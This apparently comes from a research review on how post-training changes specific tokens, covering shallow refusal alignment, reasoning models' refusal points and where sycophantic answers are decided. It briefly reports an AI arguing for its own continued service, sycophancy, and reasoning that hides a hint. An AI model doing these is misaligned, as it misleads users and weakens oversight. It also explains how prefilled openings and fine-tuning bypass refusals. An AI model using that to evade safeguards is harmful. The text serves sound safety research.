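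Every one of the mixed responses began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. With no other change, forcing the base model to start with that word raised accuracy to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain. That is a large share for one token, and the best evidence here for a pivotal position. But tokens borrowed from the trained model later in the response added another 5.2 points, more than the opening did. When Zhang and colleagues kept the opening but used the base model's own most likely token at later disagreements, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Most of the later benefit therefore came from the particular tokens the trained model chose, not merely from committing to a likely token at an uncertain position.

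Those choices are hard to recognise by eye. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct mixed responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. "Alright" and "Wait", which people associate with trained reasoning models, made up about 2%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%, although the trained model writes it nearly six times per response. Whether "Wait" helps depends on whether there is something to check at that point.

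Four percent of a long response is also more than "a few tokens." The mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained roughly 250 borrowed ones. Some of these probably did nothing, since the experiment shows only that the full set is nearly enough to produce the gain. But nobody has reduced the set to a few tokens and kept the gain. If the same share applied to a 200-token chat reply, it would be eight tokens.

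### Finding the positions without the trained model

All these procedures use the trained model at every step, to find the positions, to supply the tokens, or both. A developer could therefore use them to analyse a change that training has already made, but not to produce the same change by editing a few choices in advance.

The base model's uncertainty predicts well where reinforcement learning changes the model's choices. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which tenth of positions would show the largest divergence, using only quantities from the base model. Entropy alone scored about 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though it doesn't determine which token to write at those positions. Distance along the response scored only about 0.56, so it is a weak guide even though changes are concentrated near the start.

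*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* compared several ways of selecting tokens to replace. The change in a token's log-probability identified useful replacements best, followed by divergence, with entropy last, so the most uncertain positions are not necessarily the ones that matter most. Unlike divergence, the change in log-probability has a sign, so it distinguishes tokens that training made more likely from those it made less likely.

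### Does the pattern hold for dispositions?

In maths training, the reward usually depends only on the final answer. Most wording doesn't affect it, so there is little pressure for reinforcement learning to change every sentence. A reward for warmth, candour or deference could depend on every sentence, and training on it might change the model's choices at a much larger share of positions. The results from maths training don't settle whether this happens.

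Discarding unlikely tokens also matters more for dispositions. In its main experiments, *Sparse but Critical* kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 70% of the probability. If both models give the same token at least 70%, only that token remains and the measured divergence is zero, even if training raised its probability from 0.75 to 0.99. The paper checked its count of changed positions with full distributions, but it ran the swaps with the cut-off, so a trait that shows through rare remarks would have had little chance to appear.

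No one seems to have published a cross-sampling experiment on sycophancy, honesty or persona. The nearest equivalent tests general assistant-like behavior. In *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), a large base model writes the text, but a much smaller tuned model supplies one word whenever the probability of the base model's top token falls below a threshold, set at 0.3 or 0.4 in the main tests. The small model supplied about 10% of the output. This raised the largest Llama 2 base model's average score on 11 standard benchmarks from 33.8 to 57.9, compared with 56.7 for its chat-tuned version. GPT-4o rated the combined output about as highly as that of fully tuned models on open-ended and safety-critical requests.

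This suggests that helpfulness and some caution can come from a tenth of the words, even when another model writes the rest. But Fei and colleagues use "alignment" mainly to mean following instructions, and helpfulness ratings don't measure whether a model defers to a user's mistakes. The small model also determined when each response ended, which is itself an important choice.

Safety training can evidently change more than the opening phrase of a response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models to be safe using automatically checkable rewards, and plots the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model at each position. The divergence stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general prompts. These averages can't show whether the change is dense within a single response, because small shifts at every position could produce the same averages as large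 shifts at different positions in different responses.

For harmful dispositions, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares the probabilities that three versions of a model give to the tokens of harmful answers. The instruction-tuned version gave these tokens much lower probabilities than did the base model or a version that had become misaligned through narrow fine-tuning. When asked for one thing it wants, the instruction-tuned model favoured words such as "help" and "provide", while the other two gave some probability to "control" and "erase". It seems that a single content word can show part of the difference. Since the comparison uses existing answers, it does not show whether changing that word would make the rest of an answer harmless.

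Looking for the largest disagreements may not be a good way to find a disposition. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested ways of discovering how two models differ without knowing what to look for. A method that selected the tokens with the highest Kullback–Leibler divergence mainly found formatting differences. But a language model that read whole responses from a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice reported that the fine-tuned model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. Kempf and colleagues suggest that token-level methods may be inherently poorly suited to producing such abstract descriptions. A swap experiment avoids part of this problem, because a judge can assess the finished response for the trait and ignore the formatting.

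A test of sycophancy would need a further control. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measures how a user's opinion shifts a model's confidence in an answer, across 13 base and post-trained models. It argues that the usual measure, how often a model changes its answer, combines the effect of the user's claim with the model's initial confidence in its answer. Later training changed that initial confidence far more than it changed the effect of the claim. In the Sydney example, borrowed tokens might make the model agree with the quiz-writer by making it more deferential or by making it less sure of Canberra. To tell these apart, an experimenter would also have to measure how confidently the model answers the neutral question under the same swaps.

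## Why does training a model to refuse act mostly on the first tokens?

Updates at a few tokens explain refusal of harmful requests better than they explain any other disposition. The idea that safety training is shallow, meaning that it acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response, comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They studied Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each in a pretrained base version and a chat version trained to refuse, on a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions.

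The chat versions refuse with stock phrases. Llama-2's responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues placed phrases like these at the start of the base models' responses, let those models write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful.

| Opening given to the base model | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B |
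|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the last of these openings, Gemma's base model gave harmful responses less often than its chat version did with no opening supplied (2.1%). The base model had evidently learned in pretraining that people who say they cannot do something rarely go on to do it. An apology alone reduced harmful responses less, presumably because it can be followed by something other than a refusal.

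This shows that refusal is decided in the first few tokens, but not what training changed. To measure the change, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers that another model had written to the same instructions, and compared the base and chat versions' predictions for each next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions was much higher at the first few tokens than later, so training changed the model's output mostly at the start of the answer, at least on this text.

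A chat model would almost never write these harmful answers itself, so their later tokens carry almost no weight in the decomposition by position. Whatever training did at those tokens barely affects how often the model normally refuses. The comparison instead shows that training mostly did not teach the model to stop once a harmful answer has begun.

A further experiment tested how much the first tokens matter by protecting them during fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, Llama-2's chat version gave harmful responses to 23.4% of the instructions, up from 1.5%. When Qi and colleagues added a penalty that kept the distributions of the first five tokens close to the original model's and constrained later tokens only weakly, the model gave harmful responses to 3.2%, and its summaries were almost as good as with ordinary fine-tuning.

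### What later comparisons changed

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, found the same decline in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful instructions, the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 by the twentieth token. It also fell on harmless instructions, so some of the pattern is unrelated to safety. An assistant's style differs most from a web page's at the start of a reply, whatever the request, and *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* had already reported that tuned and base models converge as ordinary responses go on.

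The tokens that the base model still favoured more than the aligned model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and other structural elements. A late divergence of 0.5 could therefore reflect style as much as caution. It could also be a side effect of the shared parameters. By Young's analysis, such a side effect has no bearing on harm once the outcome is settled. Late divergence alone therefore does not show that training made the model safer beyond the first tokens. A better test is whether the model becomes more likely to return to a refusal.

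How far into a response the change extends also depends on the training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2's chat version to refuse 256 harmful instructions. Half the time, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. This training increased divergence from the base model at later tokens, and the model became much better at switching to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. The divergence in *SAVeR$^2$* is also sustained, rather than concentrated in the early tokens as usual.

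*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation, then a token that records its decision, and then an answer. Divergence between the versions with and without safety training was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision token and faded afterwards. This suggests that training acts where the model decides, which in an ordinary chat model is at the beginning of its response.

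### Why later tokens teach so little

Two theoretical accounts from 2026 give different explanations for why refusal training acts mostly on the first tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* considers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, and assumes that after some point in a response, the base model gives each next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small. For example, after "I cannot help with", the base model can finish the refusal without any safety training.

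The argument turns on how far probabilities move when scores move. The softmax Jacobian $A_t$ is the table of these sensitivities at position $t$, with one entry for the effect of each token's score on each token's probability. If one token already has nearly all the probability, every entry is close to zero, because there is little probability left to move. Writing $p_i$ for the probability of token $i$ and $p(y_t)$ for that of the token in the text, the bound is

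$$\|A_t\|_F^2\;\le\;1-\sum_i p_i^2\;\le\;1-p(y_t)^2\;<\;2\epsilon$$

The left side is the sum of the squared entries of $A_t$. The first inequality holds because the eigenvalues of $A_t$ lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of their squares is at most the sum of the eigenvalues, which is $1-\sum_i p_i^2$. The effect of the parameters on the probabilities is the Jacobian times their effect on the scores. If the effect on the scores never exceeds some constant $C$, the effect on the probabilities stays below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.

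This has two consequences. Late tokens of a refusal contribute little gradient, so they barely change the model. An update from early tokens also barely changes late predictions, even in harmful text the model never trained on, provided the base model is equally confident there. The second consequence is directly relevant to what Qi and colleagues measured. The paper also proves that the effect persists over a fixed number of sufficiently small training steps, although the guarantee weakens with each step.

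The assumption is much stronger than the measurements support. On 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response, the base models' probability for the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. The paper argues that this is high for open-ended language, where several wordings could work equally well, and presents the result as support for a soft version of the assumption.

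The bound is uninformative at a probability of 0.5, where a token's probability responds most strongly to its own score. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on that score is still half its maximum. A refusal also has far more late tokens than early ones. For example, one of the Llama-2 refusals that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long. So the measured confidence does not show that most of the total gradient comes from the opening. It seems safer to claim that much of the remaining error late in a refusal probably concerns which refusing phrase comes next, and that correcting it teaches the model about wording rather than about whether to refuse.

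In Young's account of training on a reward, the gradient vanishes once the outcome is settled, even if the wording of the rest is still unpredictable. Young also proves that, for weak training pressure and separate parameters at each position, the divergence from the base model at a position is at most proportional to the share of the outcome's variance decided at that position. *ShallowDefend*'s peak around the decision token fits this well.

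Qi and colleagues' own explanation is simpler and concerns the data. People who write example responses don't start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never generates the later part of a harmful answer, so it is almost never penalized there. Qi and colleagues' experiment with delayed refusals supports this explanation, since changing the examples was enough to change how far into a response the training had an effect. The signal in preference data may also be concentrated in the early tokens. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ask whether models align even better when trained on truncated preference data.

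### Models that think before they answer

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its answer, so it has time to consider a request before deciding whether to refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that four open models made little use of that time. They trained a linear classifier (a probe) on the model's internal state at the first thinking token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95, where chance is 0.5. A classifier given only the text of that token did little or no better than chance.

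So the information that predicts refusal is in the model's internal state, and most of it is there before the model writes anything. When Ri and colleagues ran similar probes across the prompt, predictions were weak until the last few positions, where they improved sharply. The probe may partly be detecting how harmful the request looks. If a model refuses obviously harmful requests and answers doubtful ones, its response would be predictable from the prompt alone, even if its internal state did not yet encode a decision.

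Ri and colleagues address this by intervening on the chain of thought. They cut it off after its first fifth and had the model answer eight times from there. Disagreement among the answers was below 0.2, on a scale from 0 (complete agreement) to 1 (an even split). When they turned thinking off, the most common outcome stayed the same for 70–97% of prompts. In 15–34% of chains, the text swung between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but most of these swings had no significant effect on the answer.

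Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, give more weight to the written reasoning. They selected prompts for which a model's answer varied between chains of thought but hardly varied once the chain was fixed. They then cut off each response after successive sentences and regenerated the rest. In a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one prompt, five opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores ranging from 0.00 to 0.98. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome settled more gradually.

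These results are compatible. Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts, most of which a model probably treats the same way every time. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts that a model treats differently from one sample to the next, so the sampled text can affect how it responds. On those prompts, no single early token seems to determine GPT-OSS's response.

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied why models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refuse less than ordinary chat models of the same family. They measured how strongly each model's internal state pointed in directions associated with refusal. The distilled models partly matched the chat models on this measure while processing a harmful prompt, but scored much lower at the first generated token. Forcing that token to be a safety-related one, such as "Safety", cut unsafe answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in the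 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Forcing longer phrases of up to eight tokens gave no consistent further benefit.

That is a large effect for one token, but these models normally open with "Okay" or "Alright" even when they go on to refuse, so their usual first word does little to determine whether they refuse. The experiment shows that replacing that word can change the response. The replacement may also make the model more cautious in general. With the full eight-token phrase, the larger model refused 22.4% of harmless requests, up from 5.2%.

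The end of the chain of thought is also sensitive. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a similar internal refusal score through the chain of thought. In models that perform poorly on safety tests, the score dropped abruptly over the last few tokens of thinking, just before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Like the drop that Yang and colleagues found between the prompt and the thinking, this one occurs at a transition between parts of the text.

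### Models that do not write from left to right

In an ordinary language model, the first token in the text is also the first one written, so it's impossible to tell whether a token's position or when it is written matters more. Diffusion language models separate the two because they start with a response that is all blanks and fill in some of the tokens at each of many steps, in any order.

In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined two such models, LLaDA and Dream. The words "sorry" and "can't" were leading candidates mostly in the first 8% of steps and the first 2–8% of positions. To separate the effect of step from that of position, they fixed the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help you." at different places in the base models' responses before the first step.

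| Place of the refusal sentence | Unsafe responses, LLaDA base | Unsafe responses, Dream base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| 1% of the way through | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| 25% | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| 75% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

The refusal's position in the response clearly matters, since the refusal was fixed equally early in generation in every case and worked best at the front. In LLaDA, a refusal placed three quarters of the way through the response still halved unsafe responses, but in Dream it had little effect there. Some of the reduction may come from the judge, which could rate a response as safer if it contains a refusal anywhere.

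Wang and colleagues found that timing also matters. Fixing a single refusal word as soon as the model favoured it helped the base models in the first few steps but did little after about the eighth. Unsafe responses usually showed signs of refusal during decoding. In LLaDA's chat version, 98% of them did, but the model fixed a refusal token in only 4.1%. *A2D* (2025) found that the divergence between aligned and base diffusion models also starts high and falls over the decoding steps, whatever order the model fills the blanks in.

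### Shallow output, deeper assessment

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that an aligned model still registers harm late in a harmful answer, even if its predictions there are similar to the base model's. They recorded models' internal states in harmful and harmless conversations every 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens into the response. At each point they took one reading at the last token of the response and another at a newly inserted assistant header, the formatting that normally marks the start of a chat model's turn.

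As the response went on, the states for harmful and harmless text became harder to tell apart at the last response token but easier at the inserted header. At the header, a linear probe separated them with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Inserting the header also led many models to refuse when they continued from it. One DeepSeek model seldom did, but the probe still worked almost perfectly on it.

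So the information needed for a refusal is available deep into a harmful response, and grows clearer as the response gets longer, but the model doesn't use it while continuing the response. This fits the shallow account because an inserted header turns the middle of a response into the start of a new turn, which is where training taught the model to refuse. Loos and Eberle also located much of the effect of fine-tuning on other traits at this kind of formatting token.

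Zhang and colleagues show that a shallow change in a model's output is weak evidence about how much the model represents internally. The probe's accuracy does not show that safety training created the signal, however, because longer harmful passages are easier to recognise and a model could learn to recognise them in pretraining.

### What other dispositions lack

Refusal training can act mostly on the first tokens because refusal has an unusual combination of features. The request usually contains all the information the model needs to choose between refusing and complying, so it can choose before it writes anything. The choice is nearly binary, and the first sentence mostly settles it. Refusals use a few stock phrases, so training can raise the probability of the same tokens across thousands of prompts. This vocabulary is narrow enough that *SafeSteer* (2026) trains refusal with a loss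 computed only over a small set of safety-related tokens. Finally, the base model can already continue a refusal once it has started.

Agreeing with a user's factual error is fairly similar to refusing. In the Sydney example, the model either endorses the claim or corrects it, and a reply that opens with "You're right" has a predictable continuation. The praise in the same reply is different because it varies in degree, can appear in any sentence, and has no opposite that would rule it out for the rest of the response.

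Honesty lacks most of these features. A long answer may need a citation in its ninth paragraph, and the model may not invent one or say that it has none until that point. The opening need not determine which it does, and an honest ninth paragraph doesn't ensure an honest tenth. The help-desk model that argued for its own continued service had no stock opening. Its self-preservation was in the reasons it gave, and on Young's analysis a reward that depended on those reasons would produce a gradient wherever the model gave them.

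A predictable continuation may be more common than the other features, because any language model tends to keep the tone it starts with. An experimenter could measure this tendency by adapting Qi and colleagues' first experiment, giving an untrained model the first five or ten tokens of a trained model's response and measuring how much of the warmth, candour or deference appears in the rest. When Qi and colleagues tested refusal, five words were enough to remove nearly all the harmful responses.

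## Is there a moment at which a sycophantic answer is decided?

When a model answers straight away, agreeing with a user's mistake resembles refusal. But a reasoning model can write dozens or hundreds of sentences before it answers, and it could give in to the user at any of them. To find out where, researchers have the model finish the same response repeatedly from each of many points, and look for a point where the mix of final answers suddenly changes.

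### Looking for jumps

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) developed this method on GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. At each position in a response, they took every candidate token with a probability of at least 5% and had the model write 30 endings from each. A second model extracted the final answers. Averaging the answer frequencies over the candidates, weighted by the candidates' probabilities, gives the chance of each answer just before the model chooses the token at that position. For a yes-or-no trait, this is $v_t$ from the decomposition by position, and the change from one position to the next is the advantage of the token written at the first.

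One of their questions asked about an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the model named Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. After that, almost every continuation gave the wrong answer. Other abrupt changes came at tokens that look trivial, such as an opening bracket. Across 30 questions from each of seven tasks, a statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses to a letter puzzle, 43% of responses to exam questions, 7% of short stories and none of the responses to a coin-flip puzzle. In six of the seven tasks, most responses had no abrupt change, usually because the model gave one answer a high probability throughout.

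The analysis takes about a million tokens per response, which writing fewer endings would reduce. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects the results. With hundreds of endings per candidate, the curves for two 8-billion-parameter models were smooth except at a few sharp forks. Most of the jaggedness in curves made from fewer endings was sampling noise, and halving that noise takes four times as many endings. With 20 endings, it was hard to tell by eye which jumps were real.

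*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured how whole sentences affect a model's answer, using 100 generated endings for each sentence. When a sentence is removed, the model often writes another with the same meaning, which makes the original look unimportant, so the study compared each sentence only with replacements that differed in meaning. In 20 responses to hard maths problems, sentences where the model set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more than sentences where it did calculations.

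### Sentences that commit a model to agreeing

Duszenko applied the sentence-level method to sycophancy in four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each conversation, the user talks about a worry or a personal stake, then asks a school science question and suggests a wrong answer. Duszenko tested each model only on questions that it had answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts. This check is lenient, because a model that is right six times in ten will sometimes be wrong even without the user's suggestion, and such an error could be mistaken for sycophancy.

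The detailed resampling results come from one of the four, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. It gave a wrong answer in 101 of 509 conversations and the right one in 408. Duszenko had it write 20 completions from each sentence boundary. Write $a_k$ for the share of completions that reach the right answer after the first $k$ sentences. The importance of sentence $s_k$ is the fall in that share:

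$$\mathrm{Imp}(s_k)=a_{k-1}-a_k$$

If 16 of 20 completions starting before a sentence are correct and 5 of 20 starting after it are, the sentence's importance is 0.55. A sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if its importance is 0.5 or above, and as a correct-reasoning anchor if its importance is −0.5 or below.

By this definition, 87% of the sycophantic responses contained a strong anchor, compared with 13% of the correct ones. Sycophantic anchors clustered between 5% and 15% of the way through the reasoning. They contained the word "user" about ten times as often as correct-reasoning anchors did, but many were unremarkable, such as one about bacteria living everywhere from the deep ocean to hot springs.

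In the paper's main illustration, the user's grandmother lost her village to a tsunami, and the user suggests that tidal waves and sedimentation are the most common events at the edges of tectonic plates. The model favours the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until its fifth sentence, which mentions the tsunami and leans towards the user's suggestion. The logarithm of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the suggested answer's then falls from 5.4 to −2.4. The sixth sentence raises it by 2.4, back to about even. So the fifth sentence had a large effect, but on this measure it hardly committed the model to the user's answer. Duszenko got these ratios by adding "the answer is" to the unfinished reasoning, which measures what the model would answer if its reasoning stopped there, not where its full reasoning would lead.

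The contrast between 87% and 13% is also partly due to the starting point. Suppose the chance of a right answer is 0.8 before the model writes anything, which is close to its overall success rate. In a response that ends wrong, the chance has to fall by 0.8, which can easily include a drop of 0.5. In a response that ends right, it only has to rise by 0.2, and it can jump by 0.5 only if it has fallen first. The paper concludes that correct reasoning spreads over many steps while sycophancy depends on single sentences, but some contrast of this kind would appear even if the model reasoned the same way in both cases. The 87% figure alone is more informative than the contrast, because a fall of 0.8 could also happen in many small steps.

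### Too many pivots

The number of anchors is harder to explain. Adding up the importance scores along a response cancels every $a_k$ except the first and last:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{Imp}(s_k)=a_0-a_T$$

For a response that ends in a wrong answer, $a_T$ is about 0, so the total cannot be much more than 1. For one that ends in the right answer, the total is about 0 or negative. The scores of all 509 responses should therefore sum to at most about 101.

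Duszenko counts 1,462 sycophantic anchors and 360 correct-reasoning anchors. Each sycophantic anchor lowers the chance of a right answer by at least 0.5, for a total of at least 731, so other sentences must have raised it by at least 630 in total. Even if each correct-reasoning anchor raised it by 1, the maximum, they would account for only 360, leaving at least 270 to come from smaller rises. If all the anchors are in the 140 or so responses that contain any, those responses average about ten sycophantic anchors each. The chance of a right answer would then have to fall by at least 0.5 about ten times in the same response, recovering in between.

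This is arithmetically possible, but it would mean that the model keeps wavering, which fits badly with a single moment of decision. The other possibility is that the published count does not follow the published formula.

Sampling noise does not explain the count. With 20 completions, the standard error is at most 0.11 for each $a_k$ and at most 0.16 for the difference between two of them. Where the outcome is evenly balanced, chance alone produces a difference of 0.5 or more about once in 450 comparisons. The paper's roughly 200,000 completions cover about 10,000 sentences, so noise would account for only about 20 anchors. The lowest threshold Duszenko tries, 0.1, is far less reliable. Noise alone would push 64% of evenly balanced comparisons past it, so the fact that 45% of sentences qualify means little.

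A better test for a single pivot would measure how much of the outcome's variance is resolved at the largest step. Twenty completions per sentence are too few for this, because the calculation squares each change and errors in either direction inflate the result. Over 20 sentences, noise could add as much as 0.5, twice the largest possible variance of a yes-or-no outcome. With 200 completions per sentence, it would add at most 0.05. The 87% figure suggests that most sycophantic responses contain at least one large swing, but not that they contain only one.

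### Sudden decisions and gradual signals

To test whether sycophancy builds up gradually, Duszenko trained probes to detect sycophantic anchors from the four models' internal states, at the last token of the prompt and at each of 30 tokens leading up to the anchor. The probes were 55–68% accurate at the end of the prompt and 73–78% accurate at the anchor, compared with 50% by chance. Duszenko concludes that the prompt does not determine sycophancy.

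A gradual build-up can be consistent with single sentences that move the outcome by 50 points, because the two findings come from different measures. Resampling measures how likely an outcome is, given the text so far. Probe accuracy measures how well a classifier can predict the outcome from the model's internal state, averaged over many responses. If one word in the fifth sentence decided the outcome, and the model were equally likely to write either version, no probe could predict the outcome from the prompt. A true pivot of this kind would therefore produce near-chance probe accuracy at the prompt.

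The rise in probe accuracy near the anchor is also ambiguous. Accuracy climbed five to eight times faster over the last five of the 30 tokens than over the first five. According to one of the paper's descriptions, those tokens run up to the end of the anchor sentence, so the probes could partly be detecting that sentence's content.

In the smallest model, the probe was already 68% accurate at the end of the prompt, which is not especially close to chance. Its accuracy rose only to 77% at the anchor, so much of what it could detect was there before the reasoning began. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites a result by Mirtaheri and Belkin that is consistent with this. They used the model's state before it generated anything to detect whether its reasoning would be bent towards a hinted answer, and this worked at least as well as monitors that read the whole chain of thought.

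A readable signal does not by itself show that a model has decided on an answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared probes with the answers a model gave when interrupted partway through a calculation. Those answers usually became reliably correct only near the end of the reasoning, and the paper warns against treating an early probe reading as evidence that the model has committed to an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also elicited answers from unfinished reasoning, but found a sharp boundary after which the final answer no longer changed.

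### Many small pushes

The best evidence against a single pivot comes from *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025). They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model exam questions with a wrong hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they chose one response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They deleted the hint from the prompt, kept the first sentence of the reasoning, and had the model finish the response 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

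The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually over the response, with no spike at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues say the hint biases a series of small decisions about which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to go back. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. With 100 completions, the standard error is at most 0.05, so noise is much less of a problem than with 20 completions.

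These results are compatible with Duszenko's because the two studies chose different responses. Macar and colleagues kept only reasoning that never mentioned the hint, which excludes open concessions to the professor, while Duszenko's anchors include many sentences that talk about the user. An open concession may well happen at an identifiable sentence, while an unspoken bias spreads over many. Macar and colleagues also deleted the hint, so their curve shows how much of its influence has passed into the written reasoning. With the hint still in place, the hinted answer might have been likely from the start.

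### What reasoning does to an initial lean

If the answer depends on what the model writes along the way, reasoning first should change how often the answer is sycophantic. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested this on six models by adding a wrong suggestion to a question, either as the user's guess or as a Stanford professor's view. The table shows how often the models abandoned correct answers when the suggestion was added.

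| Model | User's guess: direct answer → with reasoning | Professor's view: direct answer → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% → 8.2% | 83.9% → 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% → 25.1% | 50.7% → 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% → 14.5% | 50.4% → 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% → 23.9% | 77.3% → 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% → 1.3% | 21.8% → 11.6% |
| Claude-3.5 | 8.1% → 17.2% | 16.0% → 25.1% |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in every model except Claude-3.5, whose rate doubled when the user offered a guess. Feng and colleagues used a trained decoder to measure which of the two answers the three smaller open models preferred at ten stages of the reasoning. The models already favoured the user's suggestion at the first output token. During the reasoning, this preference grew in some responses and reversed in others. Some models that had answered correctly without reasoning switched to the suggestion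 when they reasoned.

Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning, but their averages partly reflect how they grouped the responses. They sorted them by the model's final answer, so each group's curve had to end near its own outcome. The reasoning text often didn't show the shift clearly. When reasoning corrected a sycophantic lean, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion. When the model gave in on a factual question, the most common pattern was reasoning that supported another answer, or none, followed by an abrupt switch to the suggested one. That switch could be called a pivot, but it comes at the end, far from the 5–15% mark where Duszenko's anchors cluster. The models also differ from Duszenko's, since Feng's three open models are ordinary chat models that reasoned only because they were prompted to.

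In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) took image questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure they tried. They replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written without pressure, left the user's wrong claim in place, and asked only for the final answer. This corrected 79.2% of the sycophantic answers on maths problems with figures, but only 31.4% on yes-or-no questions about pathology images.

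So a maths answer mostly follows the written derivation, and anything that determines the answer must do so through that text. On the pathology questions, the model could read sound reasoning and still side with the user at the last step. The maths figure also combines models with different results. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Grok-4.2-Reasoning recovered in almost every case, but GPT-5.4-Mini recovered in only half. The experiment replaced the whole chain of reasoning at once, so it cannot show whether replacing one sentence would have been enough.

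The length of the reply also matters. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a model without enough space to finish reasoning responds to an objection in much the same way whether its first answer was right or wrong, and suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction. With enough space, sycophancy and self-correction become distinct, and self-correction becomes the larger effect.

### When training adds the tendency to give in

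All these experiments study finished models. Comparisons of successive training stages can show what training changed, though they measure less of the response. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, published in October 2026, found two behaviours that developed differently. One, deference to a claim in the question, was already present in every base model. The base models even ranked sources in much the same order as the models later trained from them, giving a professor more weight than a stranger who is usually wrong.

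Capitulation, or dropping an answer after the user objects, mostly appeared after post-training. The user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or an alternative. Base models gave up at most 20% of their correct answers at nearly every level of confidence. Post-trained models gave up more than half of their low-confidence answers and 6–52% of their highest-confidence ones. Naming a wrong alternative was more effective. Post-trained models adopted it in 12–52% of cases when the user included it with the original question, and in 61–100% when the user gave it in reply to their answer.

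In the Sydney example, the quiz-writer's claim in the question may influence a base model's answer. But if the model has already answered Canberra, an objection without a supporting argument will seldom change its answer. Post-training makes such an objection far more effective.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), from the same month, reports instead that both behaviours appear before post-training in most of the model families it follows. In OLMo-3 7B, its measure of yielding jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 early in mid-training, a late phase of pretraining, when the developers introduced data containing instructions. Later training changed that measure by at most about 0.15 in either direction. In Apertus 8B, however, yielding stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because if developers now put instruction data into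 pretraining, a "base" model has already had some of the training that used to come afterwards.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found similar shares of strongly sycophantic examples in fine-tuning and preference data, but models are trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples in fine-tuning as in preference training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information between positions. It found that the base model already had the mechanism for agreeing with a wrong claim, and that instruction tuning more than doubled the average effect of its ten strongest early heads. Neither result supports the common view that preference training creates sycophancy.

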